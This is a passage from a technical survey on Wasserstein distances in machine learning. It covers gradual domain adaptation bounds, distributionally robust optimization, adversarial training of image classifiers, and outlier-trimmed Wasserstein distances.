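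They also give an example on a line, with R = 1, to show that exponential growth can occur. It fails as published. On the first intermediate distribution, moving the boundary from 0 to −0.5 lowers the ramp loss on the pseudo-labels from 1.15α₀ to α₀ and corrects every error. A small change repairs the example:

- All the negatives, which are half of the data, are at −10.
- Positives that make up 1% of the data are at −0.4, and the other positives are at 1. A boundary at 0 misclassifies the 1%.
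- Every two steps, more positives move from 1 to 0.5 and then to −0.4. Each group is half as large as the group already at −0.4.

The classifier labels the moving points correctly at 0.5 but not at −0.4. Retraining leaves the boundary at 0, because a boundary that gave the points at 0.5 a full margin would incur more loss on the wrongly labelled points at −0.4. The error therefore grows by half every two steps and reaches 17% after 14 steps. No point moves more than 0.9 in one step, and a boundary at −5 would classify every point correctly at every step.

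Stronger assumptions can prevent this growth. Kumar, Ma and Liang prove that, with unlimited data, a version of self-training ends with the optimal classifier for the target if each class is a round Gaussian, the class means move slowly relative to their separation, and the first classifier is close to optimal.

### Results on portraits and rotated digits

The main real dataset is Portraits, a collection of American high-school yearbook photographs labelled by gender. The source is the first 2,000 images (1905 to 1935), the intermediate data are the next 14,000, and the target is the following 2,000 (1969 to 1973). Another test uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with images rotated by 0 to 5 degrees in the source and 55 to 60 degrees in the target. The table gives accuracy on the target.

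| Method | Synthetic Gaussians | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier, not adapted | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The third method uses all the intermediate data but ignores their order. On rotated digits, it gains only 6 points over the source classifier, while gradual self-training gains 56.

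Regularization was essential, as the theory predicts. Without it, accuracy on rotated digits fell from 83.8% to 45.8% in a separate comparison. In ordinary supervised learning, regularization matters less as the dataset grows, but here the gap stayed large: when the researchers rotated the same 20,000 digits step by step, accuracy was 87.4% with regularization and 55.1% without.

Hard pseudo-labels also mattered. A soft label is the old classifier's estimated probability for each class. The old classifier already fits these probabilities as well as possible, so training on them may not change it. On rotated digits, soft labels gave an accuracy of 44.1%.

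Kumar, Ma and Liang then tested whether W∞ is the right measure of gradual change. They kept the rotated-digit source and target but built the intermediate distributions by mixing images from the two. The first had 5% target images, the second 10%, and so on. Total variation between neighbouring distributions was only about 0.05, but each new image was rotated about 55 degrees from the ones it replaced. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, about the same as the 33.0% from self-training directly on the target. The old classifier was not trained on anything like the new images, so adding them slowly doesn't improve their pseudo-labels.

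### The additive bound in W_p

Wang and colleagues object that W∞ can be unbounded for distributions that look close, for example because of a few outliers, while W1 and W2 stay small. A single point that moves far enough violates the condition ρ < 1/R. This is a fair objection to the theorem, but less so to its proof, which uses W∞ only to count wrong pseudo-labels. If a share ε of the data moved farther than ρ, the share of wrong pseudo-labels would rise by at most ε.

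Their own bound allows any p ≥ 1. Let Δ be the average W_p distance between consecutive distributions, measured on inputs and labels jointly, so that TΔ is the length of the whole path. With high probability,

target error ≤ source error + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

where "error" means average loss, O hides constants and Õ also hides logarithms. The first added term is the cost of the shift, and the second is sampling error that builds up over the steps. The third gets smaller as the method sees more data in total.

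As in their bound for a fixed model, the classifier must be R-Lipschitz and the loss Lipschitz. The theorem also assumes that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and that the classifiers have a limited ability to fit random labels. These conditions cover many neural networks and losses, whereas the 2020 theorem covers only linear classifiers with the ramp loss.

The new bound looks much tighter. With R = 1, a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, and ten steps of size 0.01, the old bound multiplies the source loss by (2/0.99)^11, or about 2,300. The new one adds about √2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.14 to the source loss for the shift, if we ignore the hidden constants. For a source loss of 1%, the old bound is 23, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1, and the new one is about 0.15.

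With unlimited data, however, the old bound is lower than the new one when the source loss is below about 0.006%. If the source loss is zero and every distribution is separable with the required margin, the old bound is zero and the new one is still 0.14.

### Does the metric explain the improvement?

In this example the change of metric can't be the reason. W1 is never larger than W∞, so each of the ten steps of 0.01 in W∞ is at most 0.01 in W1. The additive bound therefore covers the same path as the 2020 theorem.

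The old factor is so large because of the doubling in the second part of the proof, which counts the wrong pseudo-labels twice. Even with no shift, the factor is still 2^11 = 2,048. Kumar, Ma and Liang also prove a much better bound for this case, where the loss after T steps is at most (T + 1)α₀, or 11α₀ here.

Putting W1 into the 2020 proof would not remove the doubling. The ramp loss has Lipschitz constant at most R, so the share of wrong pseudo-labels would be at most the old loss plus R·W1. The new loss would then be at most

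2 · (old loss + R·W1) + α* + (sampling error)

which still doubles at every step.

Wang and colleagues avoid the doubling by assuming instead that the new classifier's outputs are identical to the old one's on every training point. This is reasonable for the version of self-training they write down, which fits the new classifier to the old one's outputs, because copying those outputs gives the lowest possible loss. But it brings back the soft-label problem, because the theorem describes a classifier that hardly changes, while the regularized, hard-label method that works in practice depends on the classifier changing.

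As a result, the additive bound can't show that adaptation helps. The Lipschitz bound for a fixed model limits the unadapted source classifier's added error to a constant times the W_p distance between source and target, and that distance is at most TΔ by the triangle inequality. The unadapted classifier therefore has a guarantee at least as good, without the sampling terms. In the two-point example, gradual self-training makes no errors and the unadapted classifier misclassifies every point, but the path has length 4/3, so the shift term is above 1 and the bound is useless.

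Hard-label self-training can also avoid exponential growth, provided every step is small in W1. Suppose no step is larger than Δ in W1, with labels held fixed, and that data are unlimited. Call a classifier's ramp loss on its own pseudo-labels its uncertainty:

- The uncertainty is at most α₀ at the start and rises by at most RΔ when the data move. Retraining can't raise it, because the new classifier could always copy the old one. After t steps it is at most α₀ + tRΔ.
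- The new classifier's true loss is at most its loss on the pseudo-labels plus the share of wrong pseudo-labels. Each step therefore adds at most the current uncertainty plus 2RΔ to the true loss.

Adding up the steps, the true loss after T steps is at most

(T + 1)α₀ + ½T(T + 3)·RΔ

With Δ = 0, this is the bound for no shift. For ten steps of 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 11α₀ + 0.65, which is much weaker than α₀ + 0.14. However, it holds for a classifier that changes, and it grows at most quadratically in T.

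The example with exponential growth is consistent with this, because its W1 steps are not constant in size. The amount of mass that moves grows by half every two steps. W1 adds up to 0.007 over the first two steps and 0.08 over the last two, while W∞ alternates between 0.5 and 0.9 throughout. The path's total W1 length is about 0.23, and the error rises by 0.16. W1 has an advantage when steps are large compared with the margin, because limiting it prevents the amount of moving mass from continuing to grow, which limiting W∞ alone does not.

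### The best number of steps

Wang and colleagues derive the best number of steps, T, from their bound. If the intermediate distributions lie on a shortest path, TΔ is the same for every T. The remaining terms are T/√n, which grows with T, and roughly 1/√(nT), which shrinks. Without constants and logarithms, the sum of these two terms is smallest at T = 0.63, which is less than one step. The formula for the best T therefore also requires T to be at least the source–target distance divided by the largest average step allowed. In effect, the advice is to take as few steps as that limit permits.

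The hidden logarithms can move the minimum to a larger T, but then the bound is uninformative. For a three-layer network with 2,000 examples per distribution and all constants set to 1, the bound is above 1 for every T.

Wang and colleagues found a best number of steps in experiments with gradual self-training. On all four datasets they used, the target error, averaged over 20 runs, first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased. The datasets were rotated digits, digits with shifted pixel values, Portraits, and Cover Type, a table of 54 features for predicting the kind of forest at a location, which they sorted by distance to water.

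The 2020 bound predicts this pattern more directly, although Wang and colleagues criticise it for always getting worse with more steps. It does if each step has a fixed size, but if the total shift is fixed, more steps also mean smaller ones. Suppose every point has to move a total of twice the margin in equal steps. With one or two steps, the theorem doesn't apply, because each step is at least as large as the margin. The bound's factor is 1,296 for three steps, 1,024 for four and 1,372 for five. These factors are far too large to be useful, but the trade-off makes sense. With too few steps, points cross the boundary before the classifier can adapt, and with too many, labelling errors accumulate.

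### Generating the intermediate data

Often we have few intermediate data or none. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, use the additive bound to decide what to generate. The path length TΔ is smallest when the intermediate distributions lie on a Wasserstein shortest path. Their method, GOAT, works as follows:

1. Pass the source and target images through the first two layers of the source-trained network to get feature vectors.
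2. Compute an optimal coupling between the two sets of vectors.
3. For each matched pair, place points at equal intervals on the straight line between them, weighted by the mass the coupling moves. Each position along the lines gives one intermediate distribution.
4. Run gradual self-training through these distributions.

If some real intermediate data are available, GOAT fills the gaps between them in the same way.

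Path length alone doesn't justify step 3 if p = 1. As shown earlier, fading one distribution out while fading the other in is also a shortest path under W1, and this kind of mixing failed on rotated digits. Suppose all the source mass is at one point and all the target mass is at another, a distance D away. If we mix in the target over 20 steps, each step moves a twentieth of the mass by D, so the path length is D under W1, about 4.5D under W2 and 20D under W∞. If we instead move all the mass gradually, the length is D for every p. The additive bound is tightest for W1, but both paths have the same length under W1, while the path that works is shorter under W2 and W∞.

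The next table compares gradual self-training on real intermediate data with the best GOAT result for one to four generated distributions per gap. The digits are rotated by 45 degrees.

| Dataset | Real intermediate distributions | Gradual self-training | Best GOAT result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 0 | 50.3% | 48.5% |
| Rotated digits | 4 | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Shifted pixel values | 0 | 40.5% | 79.1% |
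| Portraits | 0 | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Portraits | 4 | 82.0% | 83.6% |

GOAT helped most when the straight lines matched the real shift. Adding a constant to every pixel moves an image along a straight line in pixel space, and on that shift GOAT nearly doubled accuracy without real intermediate data. Rotation doesn't follow a straight line in pixel space, since an even blend of an upright digit and a tilted one is two faint digits, not one digit at half the angle. He et al. generate the points from features for this reason, but without real intermediate images, the generated points still didn't help with rotation.

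Other methods replace straight lines with learned flows, which move samples continuously from one distribution to the next. When there are few intermediate datasets, the gaps between them are wide and the additive bound is loose. To address this, Sagawa and Hino (2022), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows*, drop self-training and learn a reversible map that carries a target sample back through the intermediate distributions to the source, and then to a mixture of Gaussians that gives its class.

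Two bounds from 2026 keep the additive form. In one of them, *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the target error by two source-error terms, a sampling term, and the Lipschitz constants of the loss and classifier times the accumulated cost of moving the data and changing the labels. The paper's method creates each intermediate distribution by balancing its squared W2 distance from the previous one against its remaining divergence from the target. It reached 86.4% accuracy on Portraits and 51.0% on digits rotated by 60 degrees, where gradual self-training reached 76.1% and 39.9%. Kumar, Ma and Liang reported 87.9% for gradual self-training on a similar rotation, so results depend heavily on the intermediate data and features available.

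Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, use W1 explicitly. For a classifier h and a loss with Lipschitz constant L, their bound is

target error of h ≤ source error of h + L · (sum of the W1 steps) + λ*

where λ* is the lowest combined source and target error of any one classifier. They then bound each W1 step by W2, and W2 by the square root of the energy of the learned flow, which is the mean squared speed of the moving samples. A flow that moves the data efficiently therefore gives a smaller bound.

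This bound has the same weakness as the 2022 one. Since h is the same classifier on both sides, the bound could use the W1 distance directly between source and target, which is never larger than the sum of distances through intermediate distributions. The bound therefore can't explain the gains in the experiments, where the method reached 97.0% on rotated digits and 87.6% on Portraits. Huang and colleagues list 83.8% for gradual self-training and 86.4% for GOAT on rotated digits. These match figures in the original papers, which used rotations of 60 and 45 degrees respectively, so the comparison probably mixes two tasks.

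## Which shifts does a worst-case guarantee over a Wasserstein ball cover?

The bounds for a fixed model apply to one target at a known distance. A team that must choose a model before it knows the target needs a guarantee for many possible targets. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) therefore chooses the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller who knows only the mean and variance of demand should order.

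In Wasserstein DRO, the set is a Wasserstein ball: all distributions ν within W_p distance r, the radius, of a reference distribution μ. If ℓ_θ is the loss of a model with parameters θ, the task is to find

min_θ sup { ∫ ℓ_θ dν : W_p(μ, ν) ≤ r }

where "sup" (supremum) means the highest value the expression reaches or approaches. The reference is usually the empirical distribution of the training data. If the target lies in the ball, the model's expected loss on it can't exceed the worst case. Which targets lie in the ball depends on both p and r.

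### Nested balls

Because W1 ≤ W2 ≤ W∞, the W∞ ball of radius r around μ lies inside the W2 ball of the same radius, which lies inside the W1 ball. A W1 guarantee therefore covers the most shifts, but its worst-case loss is at least as high as the other two because it is taken over a larger set.

With the earlier source of 1,000 points at 0 and r = 0.1, the W1, W2 and W∞ balls all allow every point to move up to 0.1. If only one point moves, it can go up to 0.1 in the W∞ ball, 3.16 in the W2 ball and 100 in the W1 ball. In general, a share s of the mass can move up to r/s^(1/p) if the rest does not move. For finite p this distance has no upper limit, because s can be an arbitrarily small part of a single point's mass.

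With squared loss on an unbounded space, the worst case over a W1 ball can be infinite however small the radius, because, as shown earlier, W1 does not bound the mean squared error there. Over a W2 ball, the worst case stays finite if the model's error is Lipschitz.

Equal radii aren't always a fair comparison, though. To include the shift in which one point in 1,000 moves 100, the W∞ ball needs a radius of 100, while the W1 ball needs only 0.1. A W∞ ball that large also allows every other point to move 100, so the small W1 ball can give the lower worst case. If every point moves equally far, all three balls need the same radius and the W∞ ball gives the lowest worst case.

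### The W∞ ball and adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training example with a nearby altered version that has the highest loss, and fits the model to those. Write z for a labelled example (x, y), and make label changes infinitely expensive, so that only inputs move. The average loss that adversarial training minimises is then exactly the worst case over a W∞ ball:

sup { ∫ ℓ dν : W∞(μ, ν) ≤ r } = ∫ sup { ℓ(z′) : d(z, z′) ≤ r } dμ(z)

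Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, prove this for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. The proof has two halves:

- Move each source point to the place within r where the loss is highest. No mass moves farther than r, so the new distribution is in the ball, and its average loss is the right side. The left side is therefore at least as large.
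- Take any distribution in the ball. Some coupling turns μ into it without moving any mass farther than r. The loss at each destination is at most the highest loss within r of the starting point, so the average loss is at most the right side.

Researchers call these attacks pointwise because the limit r applies to each point separately. An attacker who leaves one image unchanged still can't move another by more than r.

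### How an adversary spends a shared budget

For finite p, all the points share one budget: the average of d^p must be at most r^p. A search over all the distributions in the ball would be hopeless, but the problem has a much simpler dual, which Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, use to compute worst cases:

worst case = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr^p + ∫ sup_z′ [ ℓ(z′) − λ·d(z, z′)^p ] dμ(z) }

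Here λ sets the penalty for moving points. For a fixed λ, the adversary can move each point independently to wherever the loss minus the penalty is highest. We then need to search over only one number, λ.

Every λ in the dual gives an upper bound on the average loss under any ν in the ball. For each such ν, there is a coupling whose average d^p is at most r^p. The average loss under ν equals the average of ℓ(z′) − λ·d^p, plus λ times the average of d^p. The first part is at most the integral in the dual, and the second is at most λr^p. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) gives conditions under which the best λ makes the bound exact. The loss need only be measurable and bounded below, and the transport cost can be much more general than d^p.

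The zero-one loss shows clearly how the adversary moves some points farther than others. Moving a correctly classified point with margin m to the decision boundary raises the loss by 1 and incurs a penalty of λm^p, so it is worthwhile only if m is below λ^(−1/p). The adversary therefore moves the points nearest the boundary first and continues until it has used all the movement the ball allows. Points very close to the boundary use almost none of it, which leaves enough to move others farther than r.

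Suppose the model classifies every source point correctly and, as in an earlier example, the share of points with margin below t is t. The adversary can make the model misclassify a share t of points, where t^(p+1)/(p+1) = r^p. With r = 0.01, this share is 14.1% for W1, 6.7% for W2 and 1% for W∞. The margin bounds derived earlier gave 20%, 8.8% and 1%, so for finite p they somewhat overstated the error on even the worst target in the ball.

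### The first-order rule

For small r, a simple formula gives the increase in the worst-case loss. Let g(z) be the length of the loss gradient at z. If a point moves a short distance δ(z) in the steepest direction, its loss rises by about g(z)·δ(z). The adversary wants to maximise the average of g·δ while keeping the average of δ^p at or below r^p. By Hölder's inequality, the best possible increase is

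r · ( ∫ g^q dμ )^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

so the worst-case loss rises by r times the q-norm of the gradient. The adversary reaches this maximum by making δ proportional to g^(q−1). For W2, q is 2 and each point moves in proportion to its gradient. For W∞, q is 1 and every point moves r.

The next table uses a loss with gradient 10 on 1% of the points and 0 elsewhere.

| Ball | Distance the steep 1% moves | Rise in average loss |
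|---|---|---|
| W∞ | r | 0.1r |
| W4 | 3.2r | 0.32r |
| W2 | 10r | r |
| W1 (limit as p tends to 1) | 100r | 10r |

The order p matters when a model is much more sensitive at some inputs than at others. If the gradient had the same length everywhere, every row would give the same rise.

The first-order rule assumes p > 1, so the W1 row needs care. At p = 1, the adversary can send a tiny share of the mass a long way even when r is small, so gradients at the data points are not enough. Suppose the loss is flat around all the data but higher by G at a distance D. The adversary can move a share (r/D)^p of the mass there, which raises the average loss by G·(r/D)^p. This increase is proportional to r for W1. For W2 it is proportional to r², so it disappears from the first-order rule, and for W∞ there is no increase until r reaches D. The slope for W1 is therefore the largest increase in loss per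 unit distance from any data point to any other location, which is how Mehrabi and colleagues define the case q = ∞.

Bai and colleagues turn the rule into a quick estimate of how much of its accuracy a network keeps under attack. For one common architecture, the estimate took about half a second per 100 images, compared with 401 seconds for a standard suite of attacks. The estimate is meant as a lower bound but is reliable only for small r. At the usual pointwise radius of 8/255, it exceeded the measured value for some networks.

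### What the larger balls cost

A regression example shows the tradeoff each guarantee involves. Let the input x and the noise be independent standard Gaussians, let y = x + noise, and let the model predict θx. Ordinary least squares gives θ = 1, with a mean squared error of 1 on the source.

For W2, Mehrabi and colleagues prove that the worst-case squared error of a linear model is exactly (A + r·|θ|)², where A is the model's root mean square error on the source. This equals the upper bound derived earlier for one known shift, so that bound can't be improved for linear models. The worst shift moves each point in proportion to its current error, so every error grows by the same factor. In the W∞ ball, the worst shift instead increases every error by the same amount, r·|θ|. In the W1 ball, the worst case is infinite for every θ other than 0.

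With r = 0.5, minimising each worst case gives these models:

| Ball | Best θ | Squared error on the source | Worst-case squared error | Worst case for θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W∞ | 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| W2 | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.87 | 2.25 |
| W1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | infinite |

The W1 model ignores the input because W1 is combined with a loss that grows faster than distance. With absolute error, the gradient has length |θ| everywhere, so the worst case is the source error plus r·|θ| for every p, and all three balls lead to the same model.

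For classification, W1 can add much more to the worst-case loss than W∞, even when the loss is Lipschitz. Take a linear classifier with score w·x + b and the hinge loss, which is zero for points classified correctly with a score of size at least 1. In a W1 ball of radius r, the worst-case loss is the source loss plus r times the length of w, whether or not any real point is near the boundary. For the W∞ ball, Khim and Loh show that pointwise attacks add at most that amount multiplied by the share of points that still have a positive loss after the attack. If 95% of the points still have zero loss, the W∞ ball adds at most a twentieth as much as the W1 ball. Kuhn and colleagues report that the same W1 penalty is also exact for logistic regression.

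Optimizing for the worst case doesn't always reduce performance on the source distribution. For two equally common spherical Gaussian classes with the same spread, under Euclidean distance, the same linear classifier is best on the source and in the W2 worst case. All linear classifiers through the midpoint between the class means have the same spread of signed margins, so the one with the largest average margin is best in both settings. Mehrabi and colleagues find that the two goals do conflict for other ground distances.

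### Pointwise and W2 attacks on image classifiers

Bai and colleagues tested how much the difference between the balls matters for real networks. They took classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand pointwise attacks. Their W2 attack applies the first-order rule for 50 rounds. Each round changes the images in the direction that raises the loss, with larger changes where the gradient is larger, and then scales the changes back if the test set as a whole has left the W2 ball.

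The collection had 60 networks for the l∞ ground distance, which is the largest change in any pixel value, and 20 for l2, which is straight-line distance. The table gives average accuracy.

| Ground distance and radius | Pointwise (W∞) attack | W2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| l∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 45.46% |
| l2, 1/2 | 75.78% | 61.69% |

Sharing the budget across images therefore lowers these networks' accuracy by another 12 to 14 percentage points. The true gap may be larger, because an attack doesn't necessarily find the worst distribution in the ball. The W2 results come from a single new method, while the pointwise results come from AutoAttack, an established suite of several attacks.

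The choice of loss had a large effect on the W2 attack. With a loss that works well for pointwise attacks, the W2 attack left accuracy at about 79% for both ground distances, higher than under the pointwise attacks, even though the W2 ball contains the distributions those attacks produce. The allowed perturbation was being used on images that the network already misclassified. Bai and colleagues fixed this by setting the loss to zero on those images.

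### Training against W2 attacks

In a follow-up, *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five RobustBench networks against W2 attacks with l∞ radius 8/255. They adapted TRADES, a training method that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, by replacing its pointwise attack with a W2 attack.

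A shared budget is awkward to apply during training, because each step uses only one batch of images. The follow-up estimates the root mean square gradient over the whole dataset from a random 10% of the images. It then gives each batch of 512 a radius proportional to that batch's own root mean square gradient, so batches on which the network is more sensitive get a larger share of the budget.

The fine-tuning used only original CIFAR-10 images and lasted at most 20 passes through them. The table gives each network's accuracy before and after fine-tuning, using the best of the settings tried for that network.

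| Data used to train the original network | Under W2 attack | Under pointwise attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES) | 43.0% → 50.5% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 84.9% → 83.7% |
| CIFAR-10 only (newer method) | 43.8% → 53.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 86.5% → 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 and other real images | 51.0% → 52.1% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 89.5% → 85.9% |
| 20 million synthetic images (first network) | 53.2% → 58.0% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 92.2% → 88.9% |
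| 20 million synthetic images (second network) | 52.1% → 55.9% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 92.4% → 91.5% |

All five networks became more accurate under W2 attack and less accurate on clean images. Accuracy under pointwise attack rose only for the two networks originally trained only on CIFAR-10. The W2 ball contains every pointwise attack, but raising worst-case accuracy over the whole ball doesn't necessarily raise it over the smaller set of pointwise attacks. The other three networks may also have lost some of what they learned from their additional data.

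The W2 gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the tests used the same kind of attack as the training. A different W2 attack might expose weaknesses that this one misses.

### Choosing the radius

The right radius depends on what the ball must contain. Much of the theory uses DRO against sampling error, where the target is the source distribution itself and the model has seen only n examples of it. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* reviews the rules for choosing the radius in this case. A radius of order n^(−1/max(2, k)) in k dimensions makes the ball large enough to contain the true source with high probability. As noted earlier, sampling error at this rate hardly shrinks with more data for CIFAR-10.

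Later results need only a radius of order n^(−1/2). For 50,000 examples, n^(−1/2) is about 0.004. Some of these results restrict the models, for example to linear ones. Others require only that the ball contain a distribution with the same best parameters as the source, not necessarily the source itself. All these radii shrink towards zero as n grows, so they offer less and less protection against a lasting shift.

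For a lasting shift, the same paper bounds how much worse the DRO model does on the target than the best model could. Using a W1 ball and a loss with Lipschitz constant L, the bound has three parts:

- L times the W1 distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball
- a penalty for robustness, which grows with r
- a remainder that does not depend on r.

The distance in the first part is W1(μ, ν) − r, or zero if the target is inside the ball. This follows because mixing a share t of the target into the source gives a distribution at W1 distance t·W1(μ, ν) from the source. Each extra unit of radius therefore lowers the first part by L until the ball reaches the target. After that, a larger radius only adds to the penalty. So a team has no reason to choose a radius larger than the shift it expects, and a smaller one may be better if the penalty grows quickly.

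A very large radius r makes the data irrelevant. Kuhn and colleagues describe a result that, as r goes to infinity, the best investment portfolio puts the same amount of money into every available asset. The regression model that ignored its input is a similar case.

A team that doesn't know how large the shift will be may find it easier to say how much loss is acceptable. In robust satisficing, the team sets an acceptable average loss and then looks for the model whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the target moves away in W1. In the theory and simulations of *Statistical Properties*, DRO does better when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. Robust satisficing can do better when the team knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, as a retailer might if it expects demand to rise but doesn't know by how much.

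### Guarantees from a finite sample

A company that trains on 50,000 images can compute the worst case only over a ball around those images, but it needs a guarantee for a ball around the distribution they came from. Birrell and Shen study this problem for a fixed radius, as in adversarial training. They compare the lowest worst-case loss that any model in a class can achieve around the sample with the lowest around the true source. For losses between 0 and β, the chance that the first falls short of the second by more than 2D_n + t is at most

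exp(−2nt²/β²)

and the same bound applies to an error in the other direction. D_n measures how flexible the class of models is. With n = 50,000, β = 1 and t = 0.01, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. The sample itself may be very far from the true source in W_p, but this matters less than it seems, because the theorem compares only the two worst-case losses. For a large neural network, though, D_n could be much bigger than t.

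The theorem also covers softer versions of the pointwise limit, in which each example can move up to a distance δ at no transport cost, and the cost increases beyond that. These versions fall between the strict limit of W∞ and the shared budget of finite p. Birrell and Shen cite earlier experiments in which the softer versions improved robustness.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, describe the random error more precisely. They prove central limit theorems for the lowest worst-case loss, in a version that penalizes the adversary for moving data instead of setting a fixed limit on movement. In one theorem, the value computed from a sample is approximately normal around its own average over repeated samples. That average can differ from the true value, so the theorem alone doesn't give a confidence interval for the true value. A second theorem centres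 the distribution on the true value, but for a smoothed version of the problem. Both theorems allow every possible classifier, which makes the mathematics tractable but leaves out the limits of any particular network.

### Ordinary shifts compared with the ball

The RobustBench tests measure resistance to deliberate attacks, and Bai and colleagues leave natural shifts to future work. A calculation suggests that the usual balls cover natural shifts poorly. The earlier brightness change, which adds 0.05 to every pixel value, gives a W_p of about 2.8 in straight-line distance, or 0.05 in l∞, for every p (ignoring clipping at the maximum brightness). Both are larger than the test radii of 0.5 and about 0.03, so even the W1 balls exclude this mild change in lighting.

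The balls also contain changes that are much more harmful than anything lighting is likely to do. The worst case moves each image in the direction that raises its loss fastest. In 3,072 dimensions, a step of the same length in a typical random direction raises the loss only about 1/55 as much. If the brightness change, which has length 2.8, has no special relation to the gradient, it raises the loss by roughly 2.8g/55, or 0.05g, where g is the gradient's length. The pointwise worst case at radius 0.5 raises the loss by 0.5g, ten times as much, even though the ball doesn't contain the brightness change. A ground distance that treats a uniform change in brightness as small, such as the colour distances described earlier, would help more here than a different p.

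A Wasserstein ball can contain a change in class shares only if the ground metric puts points with different labels a finite distance apart. If changing only a point's label moves it a distance κ, a small W1 ball can contain a small change in shares, but a W∞ ball needs a radius of at least κ, however small the change.

Birrell and Shen also analyse a ball that allows both kinds of change. The adversary first reweights the examples, which is measured by a divergence such as KL, and then moves them, which is measured by a transport cost. In the earlier photo collection, going from 50% to 60% cats requires a KL divergence of only about 0.02 and no movement. They cite earlier experiments in which adding the reweighting step improved robustness to attacks.

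## Can outliers be trimmed out of the distance?

Outliers can dominate W_p because a coupling has to move all the mass, however far away some of it is. If we can leave out a small share of the mass, outliers lose most of their influence. But it is hard to decide how much to leave out, because the mass that would have to move farthest may be a real part of the shift.

### Removing a fixed share

Nietert and colleagues remove a share ε of the mass from each distribution, rescale what remains to total mass one, and compute W_p. They choose the removed mass so that the result is as small as possible:

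W_p^ε(μ, ν) = min W_p( μ′/(1 − ε), ν′/(1 − ε) )

where μ′ and ν′ are what is left of μ and ν. For two samples of n points, if εn is a whole number, an optimal choice drops εn whole points from each sample.

In the next table, we apply this to the earlier source of 1,000 points at 0, with ε = 0.001, so we drop one point from each sample.

| Order | One point moves 100 | Ten points move 100 | Every point moves 0.1 |
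|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| W2 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| W∞ | 0 | 100 | 0.1 |

Trimming removes the single outlier completely and leaves the uniform move unchanged. Trimming too few outliers helps much less when p is large. If we drop nine of the ten outliers, W1 falls by 90% and W2 by 68%, but W∞ doesn't change.

The dual form shows how little the computation has to change. For W1 on a bounded space,

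(1 − ε) · W_1^ε(μ, ν) = max_f { ∫ f dμ − ∫ f dν − ε·(max f − min f) }

over functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1. Without the last term, this is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula. The penalty makes it unprofitable for f to keep changing all the way out to a few distant points. With ten outliers, f(x) = −x gives a gap of 1 and a penalty of 0.1, which leaves 0.9 = 0.999 × 0.90. The mass removed from μ lies where the best f is highest and the mass removed from ν where it is lowest, so f also helps to identify the discarded points.

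A Wasserstein GAN trains an image generator by estimating W1 with a neural network as f. Changing one line of its code is enough to trim the training images. Nietert and colleagues tested this on a mixture of 80% handwritten digits and 20% random noise, with ε = 0.25. The noise affected the generated images much less than it did with ordinary training. A larger generator, trained on 80% faces and 20% digits, produced mostly faces.

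### Accuracy under contamination

Suppose that in both the source and the target, a share ε of the observed data can come from anywhere and the rest comes from the clean distribution. The trimmed distance never exceeds the clean W_p, because removing exactly the outliers is one of the allowed choices. It can be too low, because the removal that minimizes the distance may discard clean mass and keep some outliers. Together, the discarded clean mass and the kept outliers remove at most 3ε of the clean mass from the comparison.

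How much this matters depends on the tails of the clean data. Suppose the q-th-power mean of the distance to some fixed point is at most M, for some q > p. For ε up to 0.33, Nietert and colleagues prove that the error is at most

3ε · W_p(μ, ν) + (constant) · M · ε^(1/p − 1/q)

No method can improve on the second term by more than a constant factor. The exponent comes from the two-point ambiguity described earlier. A genuine group with mass ε can lie at a distance of M·ε^(−1/q) from the rest of the data, and it contributes ε^(1/p) times that distance.

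Reducing contamination shrinks the second term more slowly when p is higher. With q = 4, halving that term requires cutting contamination by a factor of 2.5 for W1, 16 for W2 and about 4,100 for W3.

The best possible error also grows with the dimension k. If the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction, this error is of order √k · ε^(1/p − 1/2) for p < 2. With 1% contamination (ε = 0.01) in 100 dimensions, that is about 1 for W1, ignoring constants. A good robust estimate of the mean has an error of order √ε, or 0.1, in any number of dimensions.

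Trimming can recover the distance exactly if the outliers are far enough away. They are far enough if those in each sample lie farther from the clean data, and from the other sample's outliers, than any two clean points lie from each other. Keeping an outlier then always gives a larger distance than keeping clean mass in its place.

In practice, ε is unknown. For well-separated outliers, Nietert and colleagues suggest estimating it by computing (1 − δ)·(W_p^δ)^p for a range of trimmed shares δ. This quantity falls steeply while trimming removes outliers and more slowly afterwards, so the curve bends at δ = ε. In the earlier hospital example, 99% of the mass moves a distance of 2 and 1% moves 30. If the same matching stays optimal, the W1 curve falls at a rate of 30 until δ reaches 1%, and at a rate of 2 after that.

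### Small shifts and small steps

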